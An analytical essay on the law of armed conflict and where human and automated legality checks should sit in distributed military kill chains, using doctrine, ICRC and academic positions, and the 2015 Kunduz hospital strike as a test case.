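# Where to place legality checks in a distributed military kill chain

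## Kill chains, kill webs and what a legality check is

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, attacks it and assesses the result. International law limits whom and what a force may attack, so a person or software has to check the attack against those limits at one or more points in the sequence. This is simplest when one unit handles the whole sequence. Armed forces now spread the steps across sensors, software, headquarters and weapons that belong to different units. The facts that determine whether an attack is lawful become available in different places and at different times, so someone has to decide where to put the checks.

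### The six steps

US forces divide the kill chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes each one, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) use the same steps in their doctrine for all the services.

Suppose a surveillance drone is watching farmland. In the find step, its operator notices a truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher and flags it for a closer look. In the fix step, other sensors turn towards the truck, and analysts identify it and locate it precisely enough to hit. In the track step, the sensors keep it in view as it drives off; if they lose it, the staff have to fix or even find it again. In the target step, a headquarters picks a weapon, estimates the harm to civilians and obtains approval. In the engage step, the staff confirm that the truck is hostile and send the order to a weapon crew, who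 fire. In the assess step, sensors observe the wreck and the commander decides whether to strike again.

Most of the formal legal work falls in the target step. The U.S. Air Force has headquarters staff review the law of war, the rules of engagement, the likely civilian harm and the no-strike list (a database of protected places and objects). It warns that this can be the longest of the six steps and suggests running it alongside the others to save time. When the aircraft that spots a target can also attack it, as an armed drone can, the Air Force says the target and engage steps may be completed without a lengthy approval process.

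How long the staff have depends on how early they learn of the target. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to include in a plan. US air forces usually plan 72 to 96 hours ahead of the day of the attack, though building up the intelligence can take far longer. Dynamic targeting covers targets identified too late for the plan, and it may have to finish in minutes. Both kinds of targeting can apply to fixed or moving targets. Planners can handle most moving targets deliberately, and a building they have watched for days may require dynamic targeting if it becomes a target only when a particular person walks in.

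The U.S. Air Force treats the two as different in timing but the same in substance. The staff must ask all the same questions about the rocket launcher before it disappears into a barn as they would ask over three days about a planned target. Jones, a geographer who interviewed US and Israeli military lawyers, found that better surveillance had shortened the process from weeks or months to hours and, in theory, minutes. This often left the lawyers no real time to deliberate or get a second opinion. He also cites a Human Rights Watch study in which time-sensitive strikes tended to kill and injure more civilians than pre-planned ones. That is some evidence that haste does harm, although fleeting targets may also be harder to hit without harming civilians for other reasons.

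### From chain to web

In a kill web, commanders can combine any suitable sensor, command post and weapon for a single attack, whereas a kill chain fixes the combination in advance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Moving to Upgrade Its Elements of Long-Range Kill Chains* describes how this lets a unit, at least in theory, fire at a target it cannot see by using data from someone else's sensor.

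In the rocket launcher example, the drone might belong to an allied army, and the software that ranks the truck as a target might run at a joint intelligence centre. An air headquarters might approve the attack and a navy ship fire the missile. Each component is a node, a part of the network that receives information and passes on or acts on a result. The next target, an hour later, could involve an entirely different combination of nodes. The ship's crew never saw the truck, and the drone's operator does not know which missile is coming. The allies may also have different legal obligations and different orders about when they may fire.

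The idea has had several names, and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, called its version "mosaic warfare". *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018) gives the agency's example of a drone or ground robot that moves ahead of the main force, spots a tank and sends back the coordinates so that a launcher in the rear can destroy it. The official most closely associated with the concept admitted that this was not yet possible, partly because the equipment could not exchange that kind of information. His former deputy saw the appeal in the number of possible combinations, which runs into the thousands if every sensor can reach every decision-maker and every decision-maker can reach every weapon. Twenty sensors, five headquarters and thirty weapons, for example, would make 3,000 different chains. Having so many chains improves resilience but creates a problem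 for lawyers, because nobody can rehearse the handover of legal information for each one separately.

DARPA funded research on the idea, which *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) traces through the agency's calls for proposals. In 2019 DARPA sought proposals for splitting the find-to-assess functions across a mix of crewed and uncrewed platforms, and in 2021 it asked for ways to recombine them at the speed of the mission.

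DARPA's *ACK* describes a related programme that borrowed methods from e-commerce. Commanders who need something done to a target receive offers from units across the services, as buyers do in a marketplace. The units can offer an effect without revealing how they would produce it. This protects secret capabilities but complicates a legality check. A collateral damage estimate forecasts the civilian harm that a given weapon would cause at a given place and time, so a commander who does not know which weapon would be used cannot make one. The unit supplying the weapon would have to make the estimate or disclose enough for someone else to do so.

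Parts of this now exist. DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) reports that the marketplace tool and a second program, STITCHES, which helps incompatible systems exchange data, were part of an Air Force demonstration with live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries. STITCHES later became a fielded Air Force system, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Air Force Marks Transition of Automated Translation Tool from DARPA*. DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office strategy* no longer uses the word "mosaic", but the office's interests still include "disaggregated" find-to-assess functions.

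The larger effort is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, which the Pentagon began in 2019 to connect forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace with one another and with allies. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, stresses that CJADC2 is a concept, not a single system. The Pentagon announced a "minimum viable" version in February 2024 (Demarest, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*, 2024). A year later GAO found that the services were still pursuing their projects largely in isolation, had no common way to measure progress, and were kept from sharing data by classification rules. All three of its recommendations were still open in July 2026. Work continues with allies taking part, according to The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization*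 (2026). For its share of CJADC2, the Army has a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, MeriTalk reports, but in August 2026 GAO recommended that it first produce a detailed schedule and an estimate of the total cost.

Software for finding and ranking targets has spread much faster. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven's users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, and that in March the deputy defense secretary ordered the department to make it a permanent budgeted programme by the end of the fiscal year. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, an average of about 340 a day, or one every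 four minutes.

So a planner in late 2026 is more likely to face a partial kill web, with good links between some nodes and poor links between others, than a complete one in which everything connects to everything. The planner is also likely to face enough proposed targets to strain any check that relies on a few people reading carefully.

### What a legality check is

A legality check is a human or automated step that tests a proposed attack against the law or the rules of engagement and can act on the result. Checks differ in what they test, who or what performs them, and what they can do in response.

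A legality check mostly applies three principles of the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose that protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires the attacker to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

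Rules of engagement are a force's own orders about when and how it may fight. The U.S. Air Force describes them as a framework that combines law, national policy and mission needs. They are often stricter than the law, but they cannot permit what the law forbids. NATO (2022) includes a national comment on its targeting doctrine that a place may be on the no-strike list for policy reasons, so attacking it would not always be illegal. Software that blocks such an attack enforces an order without establishing that the attack would be illegal, and a commander who wants to override it needs to know whether the law or only policy forbids the attack. It is a mistake to treat every listed place as protected by law, but it is more dangerous to assume that any unlisted place may lawfully be attacked, because the attack may still be grossly disproportionate.

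The traditional checker is a legal adviser, who advises the commander but does not make the decision. Jones found that commanders sometimes look to advisers for something close to permission, and one lawyer described himself as "the sole remaining impediment to a sentence of death." An adviser can weigh unfamiliar facts, but works slowly and can consider only the facts that reach the operations room.

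A coded rule is far quicker. It can compare the coordinates of the rocket launcher with the no-strike list, or block a weapon's release when the last sighting is more than ten minutes old. It always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but it cannot account for anything its programmers did not write down.

An AI model falls between the two. It can estimate from video whether the figures near the truck are children, which no simple rule can do, but it returns a probability, and its mistakes are harder to foresee. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, separates military AI that supports human decisions from AI that makes and carries out decisions itself. A model that flags the children to an officer is the first kind, but the same model is the second kind if it can stop the missile on its own, even if it can only decide to hold fire.

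Having a human in the process does not guarantee a working check. In Airwars' fictional *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence behind a risk score that software has assigned to a man. The analyst skips part of the evidence and confirms the score. The story is not evidence of how often this happens, but this arrangement would look the same as a careful human review on an organisation chart.

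At its weakest, a check annotates, which means it attaches a note to the target's file. A check can also warn, which interrupts somebody but lets them carry on. It can refer the case to a more senior target engagement authority, the military's term for the person who can approve a particular attack. Or it can block, so that nothing happens until someone with the right authority lifts the block. Errors do more harm as these powers grow. People can ignore a mistaken note, but a mistaken block may stop an attack on the launcher and leave it free to fire its rockets at a town. It seems sensible to let a check block only where it is rarely wrong, or where the harm it guards against is very serious.

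In a kill web, it also matters whether a check is local or joint. A local check uses information from only one node, such as when a drone's software recognises a red cross on a roof, while a joint check needs information from two or more. Proportionality nearly always requires a joint check, because different nodes usually hold the information about the target's value, the weapon's power and the number of people nearby.

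A legality check in a kill chain is different from the legal review of a new weapon, although people often confuse the two. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 member states, requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out such reviews. The United States, which has not joined the treaty, reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. Its reviewers ask whether a weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited category, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. The US Army requires a new review when a modification substantially changes a weapon's intended use or expected effects.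 It is less clear when retraining a weapon's software requires one. The Lieber Institute discusses an enemy who puts tires on tanks to fool targeting software, which the other side must then update within hours.

A weapons review can establish that a missile is lawful to own and, in general, to use, but not whether a family is asleep in the farmhouse beside the rocket launcher being targeted. The review can also set conditions, such as a ban on using the missile in towns, which a legality check must then enforce in each attack.

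### Early or late

When the drone first films the truck, its software has a picture and a position. Nobody has chosen a weapon, an aim point or a time, so a check at that moment can do little to assess proportionality, but it can detect that the truck is really an ambulance. If the check raises doubts, the staff often have time to send a second drone, wait for the truck to leave the farm, or drop the target.

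Once the missile is in the air, nearly all the missing facts exist. The weapon and the place of impact are settled, and a camera on the missile may show who is standing there. But the check must be finished within seconds, and the only choices left are to let the missile continue or, if its design allows, to divert or abort it. At the target step, which comes in between, the weapon is known and a human authority can still change the plan. That step also depends on what other nodes have reported, and in dynamic targeting it is the one everyone wants to shorten. Whoever places a check has to judge how long it can wait for the facts and still leave time to act on the answer.

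## The legal questions an attack raises and when each can be answered

Most of the questions a legality check must answer come from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which lists the precautions an attacker must take. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats all these duties as customary law too, which binds even states outside the treaty, such as the United States. Staff can answer some of the questions with a picture and a map, but others depend on facts that do not exist until somebody has picked a weapon and a time.

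### What Article 57 requires

Before attacking the truck on the farm in the example, the staff must do everything feasible to verify that it is a military objective, that it has no special protection and that nothing else in the treaty forbids attacking it. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A purpose-built rocket launcher makes that contribution by its nature, while a farmer's truck that soldiers have borrowed to carry rockets makes it only by use and becomes a civilian truck again when they hand it back. A person's status can change within seconds, because nobody may attack a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight.

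Special protection needs its own check because the law protects some objects even when they are military objectives. For example, the treaty forbids attacking a dam, with narrow exceptions, if the attack would release the water and cause severe civilian losses.

Once they have a lawful target, the staff must take all feasible precautions in choosing the weapon and the method of attack to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimize it. The commentary to the ICRC's *Draft additional protocols* (1973) lists factors that affect this harm, including where the civilians are, the terrain, the weapon's accuracy, the weather and what the target contains. In a kill web, no single node is likely to have all of this information.

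The staff must also refrain from a disproportionate attack. The ICRC counts indirect civilian harm that an attacker could reasonably foresee, which might include disease after a strike cuts off a town's water. States disagree about how broadly to assess the military advantage. Ten of them, including Australia, France, Germany and the UK, consider the advantage expected from the attack as a whole, as does the US law of war manual. The ICRC accepts that several strikes on the radars of one air-defence system can count together, but insists that the whole must be a finite event with defined limits. If the advantage depends on the whole attack, a missile crew given one of thirty targets cannot judge it, because only the headquarters that planned the operation knows how the strikes fit together.

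Comparing targets also requires information about a wide area. If several targets would bring a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Destroying an ammunition depot in a forest might stop the launcher from firing as effectively as hitting the truck beside the farmhouse, but a drone following one truck cannot show whether it would. The attacker must also give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A warning would give the launcher's crew time to drive away, but it may do little to hinder an attack on a bridge.

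The duty that matters most for late checks is to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection or that the harm would be excessive. The 1973 draft gave this duty to "those who launch an attack". Its commentary explained that the planners' earlier observations might be partly wrong and that circumstances might have changed profoundly since. The final text requires the attack to stop but does not specify who must stop it, which leaves a practical gap in a kill web. If a school bus pulls up beside the truck, the drone's operator may be the first to know, but only the ship's crew can divert the missile. The network's designers have to give the people who learn such things a fast way to reach the people who can act on them.

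Several of these duties require only what is feasible, meaning what is practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC's 1973 draft of the verification duty let governments choose between requiring attackers to "ensure" that they had identified a military objective and requiring them to take "all reasonable steps" to do so. Britain objected that "ensure" implied an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the negotiators settled on "everything feasible". An attacker who makes an honest mistake after a thorough effort therefore does not breach this duty, but one who attacks carelessly may breach it even if the attack hits a tank.

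### Whom the duties bind

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets, choose weapons with care and refrain from excessive harm. At the conference that negotiated the treaty, Switzerland argued that only high commands could bear these duties, and Austria argued that only a higher level of command could take such precautions. Switzerland ratified the treaty with a reservation to this part of the article and withdrew the reservation in 2005.

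Most states now read the phrase more broadly, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a working paper by a professor of international law at the University of Exeter. The UK's manual extends responsibility to anyone with any discretion in how the attack is carried out, from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. The 1973 commentary also supports the broader reading, since the ICRC meant the precautions to apply to everyone who plans, decides on or launches an attack, "whatever the level of the command".

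The UK's test suits a kill web because it depends on who makes the choices, whatever their rank or unit. An air headquarters that picks the target and the weapon clearly has discretion, as does a ship's crew that may choose when to fire or the missile's direction of approach. An analyst who accepts or rejects the software's suggested targets is a harder case. He may never see the attack plan, but rejecting a target can prevent the attack, and accepting one influences everything that follows. It seems safer to treat him as one of the planners.

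Someone can be bound by a duty without being well placed to fulfil it. When the UK ratified the treaty, it stated that commanders necessarily decide based on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A crew who have only a set of coordinates can verify very little, so a force that relies on them to catch a mistaken target has put the check in the wrong place.

### Verification, stage by stage

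Sari divides target verification into four parts. Information gathering means collecting evidence about the target and its surroundings. Reliability assessment means judging how far that evidence can be trusted. Legal characterisation means deciding whether what the evidence describes is a lawful target. Individuation means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed.

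Individuation is the easiest part to overlook. The treaty requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and Sari takes this to mean particular people and objects, not types. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives must still check that the vehicle on the screen is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. He finds support in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, whose appeal judges looked at who the targets were in each incident and refused to decide whether attacks were lawful from the character of whole zones.

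Sari then maps the four parts onto NATO's cycle for deliberate targeting. Suppose intelligence staff suspect that an enemy brigade is running its operations from a hotel. In *discovery*, they detect and locate the hotel, using standards the command has already set for the accuracy and freshness of such data. This step does not settle whether the hotel is a military objective.

In *development*, analysts build a folder on the hotel and consult legal advisers about whether an attack would be lawful. Denmark's manual calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another. *Quality control* then tests whether the folder is accurate and current and whether its sources are credible. Sari considers this reliability assessment hard to automate because it depends on judgements about sources.

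*Validation* is the formal legal characterisation. Headquarters staff decide whether the hotel is a lawful target and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack. They judge the hotel as the folder describes it, possibly weeks before anyone fires. Other staff then choose the weapon and assess proportionality. At *command approval*, the commander confirms that the earlier legal findings still hold and takes responsibility for them. The last step, *positive identification*, is individuation. The aircrew or weapon crew confirm that the building in their sights is the one in the folder.

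Sari concludes that the attacker performs only part of the duty at each stage. The attacker has fully met it only after positive identification. A legality check at a single stage is therefore not enough, however senior the officer who makes it.

The mapping is based on doctrine, so it shows where the work should happen but is no evidence of how well staff do it. Sari cites the scholar Merel Ekelhof, who warns that positive identification may rest on a single source that gives no information about whether the object is a lawful target. The aircrew can be certain that they have found the right hotel without knowing whether the brigade is still inside. Similarly, the UK's manual notes that an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit deploys elsewhere. Positive identification therefore completes the duty only if somebody has kept the earlier answers up to date. The Danish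 and Norwegian manuals likewise state that a place on an approved target list does not fulfil the duty.

Dynamic targeting compresses the same work, often into a single cell. Finding the truck replaces discovery, and fixing it gathers the information that development would have gathered. Tracking keeps the truck distinguished from other objects until the attack. The target step combines validation with command approval. Sari does not assign quality control to any of these steps. A planner should therefore assign someone to test the reliability of the evidence in a dynamic attack, since everyone could easily assume that someone else had done it.

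### How certain the attacker must be

Article 57 does not specify how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. If doubt remains, the treaty requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian, and that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. It does not define how much doubt triggers the presumption, and Sari shows that national manuals disagree. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty, the strictest authority he cites, requires attackers to seek more information even if their doubt is slight. Many reject that as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete.

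France and Spain require "reasonable certainty" that a target is lawful. Norway requires only that the target be more likely lawful than not. The UK gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". The United States requires an honest and genuine belief, held in good faith, which rules out attacks based on "mere speculation". Its manual adds that being a male of military age is not enough on its own to make someone a target. Israel's Supreme Court has said that an army bears a heavy burden if it wants to treat a civilian as taking a direct part in hostilities.

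Suppose analysts put the chance that the truck is a launcher at 60 percent. A Norwegian officer could treat that as sufficient, but a French officer probably could not. If a Norwegian headquarters passes the truck to a French ship with only the word "verified", the ship's crew will not know that the target failed to meet their own standard. The message would have to include the evidence, or at least the standard that the headquarters applied. Writing "positively identified" instead would not solve the problem, because NATO defines positive identification by reasonable certainty, and Sari regards such military standards as policy, not as proof of where the legal threshold lies.

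Sari thinks the necessary certainty depends on the military advantage at stake and on the harm that a misidentification would do, so he considers it a mistake to look for one fixed threshold. An attacker should want better evidence before hitting a house, for example, than before hitting an empty field. A single confidence setting in software could therefore be too lax for a town and too strict for a launcher that is about to fire. Choosing the setting is partly a legal decision, so engineers should not make it alone.

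The sliding scale has a weakness, though, because the estimate of military advantage usually comes from the same intelligence as the identification. If analysts have mistaken a water tanker for a launcher, they will also have overrated the value of destroying it, and so will accept weaker evidence. A force that uses a sliding scale should at least set a minimum standard of evidence below which no advantage can justify an attack.

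### When the weapon picks the target

In the cases so far, a person has chosen a particular target, such as a truck or hotel, before the weapon is launched. Some weapons select their own targets. An operator specifies a type of target and an area, such as enemy air-defence radars within a certain valley, and the weapon searches for a match and attacks it. The Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar emissions, works this way. The ICRC and Sari disagree about how much of the legal assessment people can complete before launching such a weapon.

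Sari reads the ICRC as requiring the operator to complete target verification by the moment of activation. He argues that this is impossible because there is no individual radar to verify at that point. The operator can establish that enemy radars are lawful targets and can set how close a match must be, but only the weapon will encounter the particular radar. He argues that the proportionality assessment can't be completed by then either, because nobody can estimate the harm around a target whose location is still unknown.

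Sari argues that if only people may make the legal assessments, and they must make them before launch, no weapon that selects its own targets could ever be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that it is not seeking to prohibit all autonomous weapons. Sari thinks the ICRC must therefore give up the claim that legal assessments can never be delegated to a machine.

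The ICRC's 2026 text supports much of this reading. It treats the attack as beginning when the weapon is activated, and it requires commanders to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active. It says people can make these assessments only before activation, because the weapon then acts without them. It also says users "must ensure" that whatever triggers a strike will be a military objective when the weapon hits it. The negotiators of the 1970s rejected the verb "ensure" for the duty of verification. But the ICRC's sentence is about the rule against attacking civilian objects, and Sari, not the ICRC, applies it to verification.

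The ICRC's chapter on precautions is harder to reconcile with Sari's account. It requires attackers to collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Sari quotes only the part about the launch. The ICRC adds that advance instructions alone are not enough, and that the weapon's design should let its user monitor events and deactivate it in time. If it does not, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC therefore expects a complete legal forecast before launch and continued human care, including verification, after activation.

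This weakens Sari's description of the ICRC's position more than it weakens his argument, because someone or something still has to decide that this particular signal comes from an enemy radar. The ICRC would call matching the signal to a radar a technical task, which a machine may perform. Sari replies that matching mixes fact and law, so the two cannot be neatly separated. He seems to be right on the wording of the treaty, because a forecast about every radar in the valley does not verify the one that the weapon hits.

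The ICRC's proposal is a good practical answer. It would allow these weapons to be used only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and within a limited time and area. Almost anything that matched the weapon's target profile would then be a lawful target, so much less would depend on which object the weapon struck. In the ICRC's example, a weapon that searches for the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that searches for utility trucks used by soldiers may well attack civilians fleeing in similar trucks.

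The ICRC and Sari both call for a check before launch, on the category of target, the area and the time, and another after launch, on the individual target. They disagree about who may carry out the second check. The ICRC wants a person who can intervene, and adds that choosing a fast autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that a different weapon would have made feasible. Sari agrees that, other things being equal, people must take part where they can feasibly do the job more reliably. But if waiting for them would destroy the military advantage, he would let a sufficiently capable machine do all of the verification. He considers judging proportionality beyond current AI, so he suggests either sending the weapon's information back to a person or programming the weapon to break off the attack when it detects a risk to civilians.

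### The questions side by side

The table gives the earliest stage at which staff can usefully answer each question, with the dynamic targeting step in brackets where it differs. Staff may need to revisit an early answer before the attack, and the last column lists the events that should prompt this.

| Legal question | Information needed | Earliest stage | What makes the answer go stale |
|---|---|---|---|
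| Does the target have special protection? | No-strike list, protective emblems, exact location | Discovery (find), for sites that are listed or marked | A new hospital or shelter; an outdated list; a moving target that stops beside a protected site |
| Is the evidence reliable? | Age, origin and independence of the sources | Quality control (no step of its own) | Time; enemy deception; a source that proves wrong |
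| Is it a military objective? | What the object or person is and does, and the advantage of attacking now | Development, with a formal answer at validation (target) | Soldiers leave or return a borrowed object; a fighter surrenders or is wounded; the advantage disappears |
| Do the rules of engagement allow the attack? | Current orders of every force that takes part | Validation (target) | New orders; a weapon from a different country |
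| Would another target bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians? | The possible targets and their surroundings, side by side | Nomination, before command approval (target) | Civilians move; an alternative target appears or disappears |
| Which weapon and method would do least harm to civilians? | Available weapons, their accuracy and effects, terrain, weather, people nearby | After validation, when staff match weapons to the target (target) | A substitute weapon; a new aim point; a change in the weather |
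| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Collateral damage estimate, indirect effects, expected military advantage | Once staff know the target, weapon, aim point and time, before command approval (target) | Civilians arrive; the attack slips to a busier hour; the target loses value |
| Must the attacker warn civilians? | Who may be affected, and whether a warning would defeat the attack | Once staff know the target and approximate time (target) | A new time or place; civilians return after the warning |
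| Is this the object that was assessed? | A current observation to compare with the target's file | Positive identification, just before the attack | A break in tracking; similar objects nearby; any delay before impact |
| Must the attack stop? | Current view of the target and a working link to the weapon | From command approval until the weapon can no longer be diverted | Any new movement at the target; loss of the link |

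## Why one node may not see enough, with two strikes as tests

Many of the questions in the table depend on facts held by different nodes. One response is to give every node its own check and rely on the checks together to stop every unlawful attack. This works perfectly for some rules but cannot work for others, however accurate each check is. A planner can tell which rules are which with a short argument that requires no knowledge of the equipment.

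### What local checks can enforce

Suppose two nodes handle the attack on the truck. The headquarters knows how much military advantage to expect, and the sensor, here the drone and its operator, knows how many civilians are nearby. Either node can block the attack, but each must decide without the other's information. Let A be the set of advantage levels that the headquarters will let through, and H the set of civilian harm levels that the sensor will let through. An attack goes ahead only if its advantage is in A and its harm is in H. The set of all pairs of advantage and harm that meet both conditions is the product of A and H, written A × H. A third node that blocks on its own information adds a third factor.

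Checks enforce a rule perfectly if they stop every attack the rule forbids and no others. Local checks can do this only if the permitted attacks form a product. To test a rule, we can take two permitted attacks and swap what one node knows about them, which produces two mixtures. Nodes that let the original attacks through will also let both mixtures through, because each node sees only something it has already accepted. If the rule forbids either mixture, no combination of local checks can enforce it perfectly. Local checks are enough if every possible swap produces only permitted attacks.

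Swapping what other nodes know makes no difference to a no-strike list, because the list forbids an attack based on the aim point alone. The same is true of an area limit, and of an expiry time, which depends only on the clock. A planner can also combine such rules. "Inside the box, off the list and before 14:00" is still a product, because three nodes can each test one part. Even a coalition's rules of engagement can work this way, if each ally can test the attack against its own orders using its own information and any ally can block the attack.

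The problem usually comes from exceptions to a rule. If an order forbids hitting a listed building unless the commander has lifted the listing, the node with the aim point also needs information about a decision made elsewhere.

Proportionality fails the test. An attack on a missile factory beside a block of flats may be lawful because the advantage is great, and an attack on a lone supply truck in a field may be lawful because the harm is slight. If what the sensor sees is swapped between the two cases, one of the resulting combinations is an attack on the supply truck beside the block of flats, the kind of attack the rule exists to forbid.

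The table sorts 100 imaginary proposed attacks by what each node knows.

| | Sensor: low expected civilian harm | Sensor: high expected civilian harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Headquarters: high military advantage** | Allow (40 attacks) | Allow (20 attacks) |
| **Headquarters: low military advantage** | Allow (30 attacks) | Block (10 attacks) |

One of the nodes has to block the ten unlawful attacks. The headquarters sees only that their advantage is low, so it cannot tell them from the 30 lawful attacks with low advantage and has to stop all 40. The sensor sees only that their harm is high, so it has to stop 30 attacks, 20 of them lawful. But if either node sends the other a single yes-or-no message, such as "the advantage is low", they can stop exactly the ten unlawful attacks.

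The law rarely requires anyone to attack, so a force that cannot connect its nodes can still comply by having the sensor block every high-harm attack. In this example, the force would give up 20 of its 90 lawful attacks. That may be acceptable in a limited operation. In a major war, commanders who keep losing important targets will probably press for a looser check, which would let unlawful attacks through if the force has only local checks.

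The table greatly simplifies proportionality, which in practice is a judgement. Advantage and civilian harm have no common unit, both are forecasts, and a high advantage does not make an attack lawful if the harm would still be excessive. But local checks would still block lawful attacks in a more detailed model. Suppose that staff grade both quantities from 1 to 10, and that an attack is lawful if its harm grade is no higher than its advantage grade. Of the 100 possible combinations, 55 are lawful. The best local checks that never let an unlawful attack through would require an advantage of at least 5 and a harm of at most 5, which allows only 30 of the 55. As the grades become finer, the share of lawful combinations allowed falls towards half. The combinations would not be equally common in a real war, so the share of lawful attacks blocked could be larger or smaller.

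The argument applies only to nodes that block attacks using only their own information. If the sensor refers a high-harm attack to the headquarters instead of blocking it, the referral supplies the missing fact, and the two nodes check the attack jointly. The argument also assumes that every combination can occur. A force that uses a weapon only far out at sea, where no civilians are present, will not meet the high-harm cases, so local checks may be enough. The ICRC's proposal to keep weapons that choose their own targets away from civilians would have the same effect.

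Putting the nodes in sequence does not help by itself. If the headquarters approves both high-advantage and low-advantage targets, a missile crew who receive an approved target do not know which kind they have. They would need an approval record, which is signed data that travels with the target and states how much civilian harm the headquarters thought the target could justify.

Individuation also fails the swap test. Suppose on Monday the headquarters approves an attack on an enemy-occupied hotel and the crew aim at that hotel. On Tuesday it approves an attack on a barracks and the crew aim at the barracks. Both attacks should go ahead. But if the crew had Monday's view on Tuesday, they would be aiming at the hotel with an approval for the barracks. The enemy may have left the hotel by then, but each node has seen only something it accepts. Someone has to compare the approval with the view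 through the sights. Choosing the least harmful weapon, or the least dangerous of several targets, usually needs a joint check too, because it depends on comparing facts from several places.

A node can also run a check alone only if it has all the facts the check needs. To use a no-strike list, it needs both the list and the true aim point. If one node has the list and another has the aim point, even this simplest check requires both nodes.

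### Scattered, missing and overridden facts

When an unlawful attack gets through, it helps to ask what information the nodes held between them just before it. If that information showed that the attack was unlawful, but nobody had combined it, the remedy is to connect the nodes and assign a person or software to compare what they hold.

If even the combined knowledge would not have revealed the problem, the necessary facts were missing, perhaps because nobody had looked at the site, or not recently. Better connections cannot supply those facts and may do harm, since they spread the same wrong entry to more people, each of whom may take it as confirmation. The remedy is to look again or to set an expiry time for evidence.

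Sometimes the person who approved the attack knew about the problem and went ahead anyway. Preventing such an attack requires rules for who may override a check and what they must do first, since neither more information nor better links would have stopped it.

One strike can involve all of these. Distinguishing them matters because a force that misreads its failure will probably choose the wrong remedy, and it is easier to buy a faster network than to adopt a rule that restrains senior commanders.

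### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

A US AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz at night. The gunship, an aircraft that circles a target and fires heavy guns at it, was supporting US special forces, who were supporting Afghan troops. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran the hospital. *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, by CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region, reports that military investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and found that the attack killed at least 30 people. MSF counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff (Doctors Without Borders, 2016).

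The crew meant to attack a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres away. MSF had given the hospital's correct coordinates to several US officials, and the US military had entered them in its no-strike database, but the crew had no ready access to the database during the strike. In the dark, they also could not readily see a red cross or similar emblem on the hospital, which broadly matched the description of their target.

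General John Campbell, who then commanded US forces in Afghanistan, gave more detail when he announced the findings in November 2015. The coordinates of the intended building led the aircraft's sights to an open field, so the crew looked for a building that fitted the description. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram airfield. Staff there had the no-strike list but didn't realise that the coordinates matched an entry on it.

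This failure came mainly from scattered facts. The crew knew where they were aiming, and other people knew that a hospital stood there. But after the message to Bagram, a single headquarters had both the list and the aim point for about a minute, and the attack still went ahead because nobody compared them in time. Software could have compared them almost instantly, but it would also have needed the power to hold the crew's fire, or a very quick way to reach someone who could.

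The timing of the check mattered as much as the list. If staff had compared the intended building with the no-strike list before the mission, they would presumably have concluded, correctly, that it posed no problem. Only a check on the building in the crew's sights could have caught the mistake. A copy of the list on board, linked to the gunsight, would have made this a local check.

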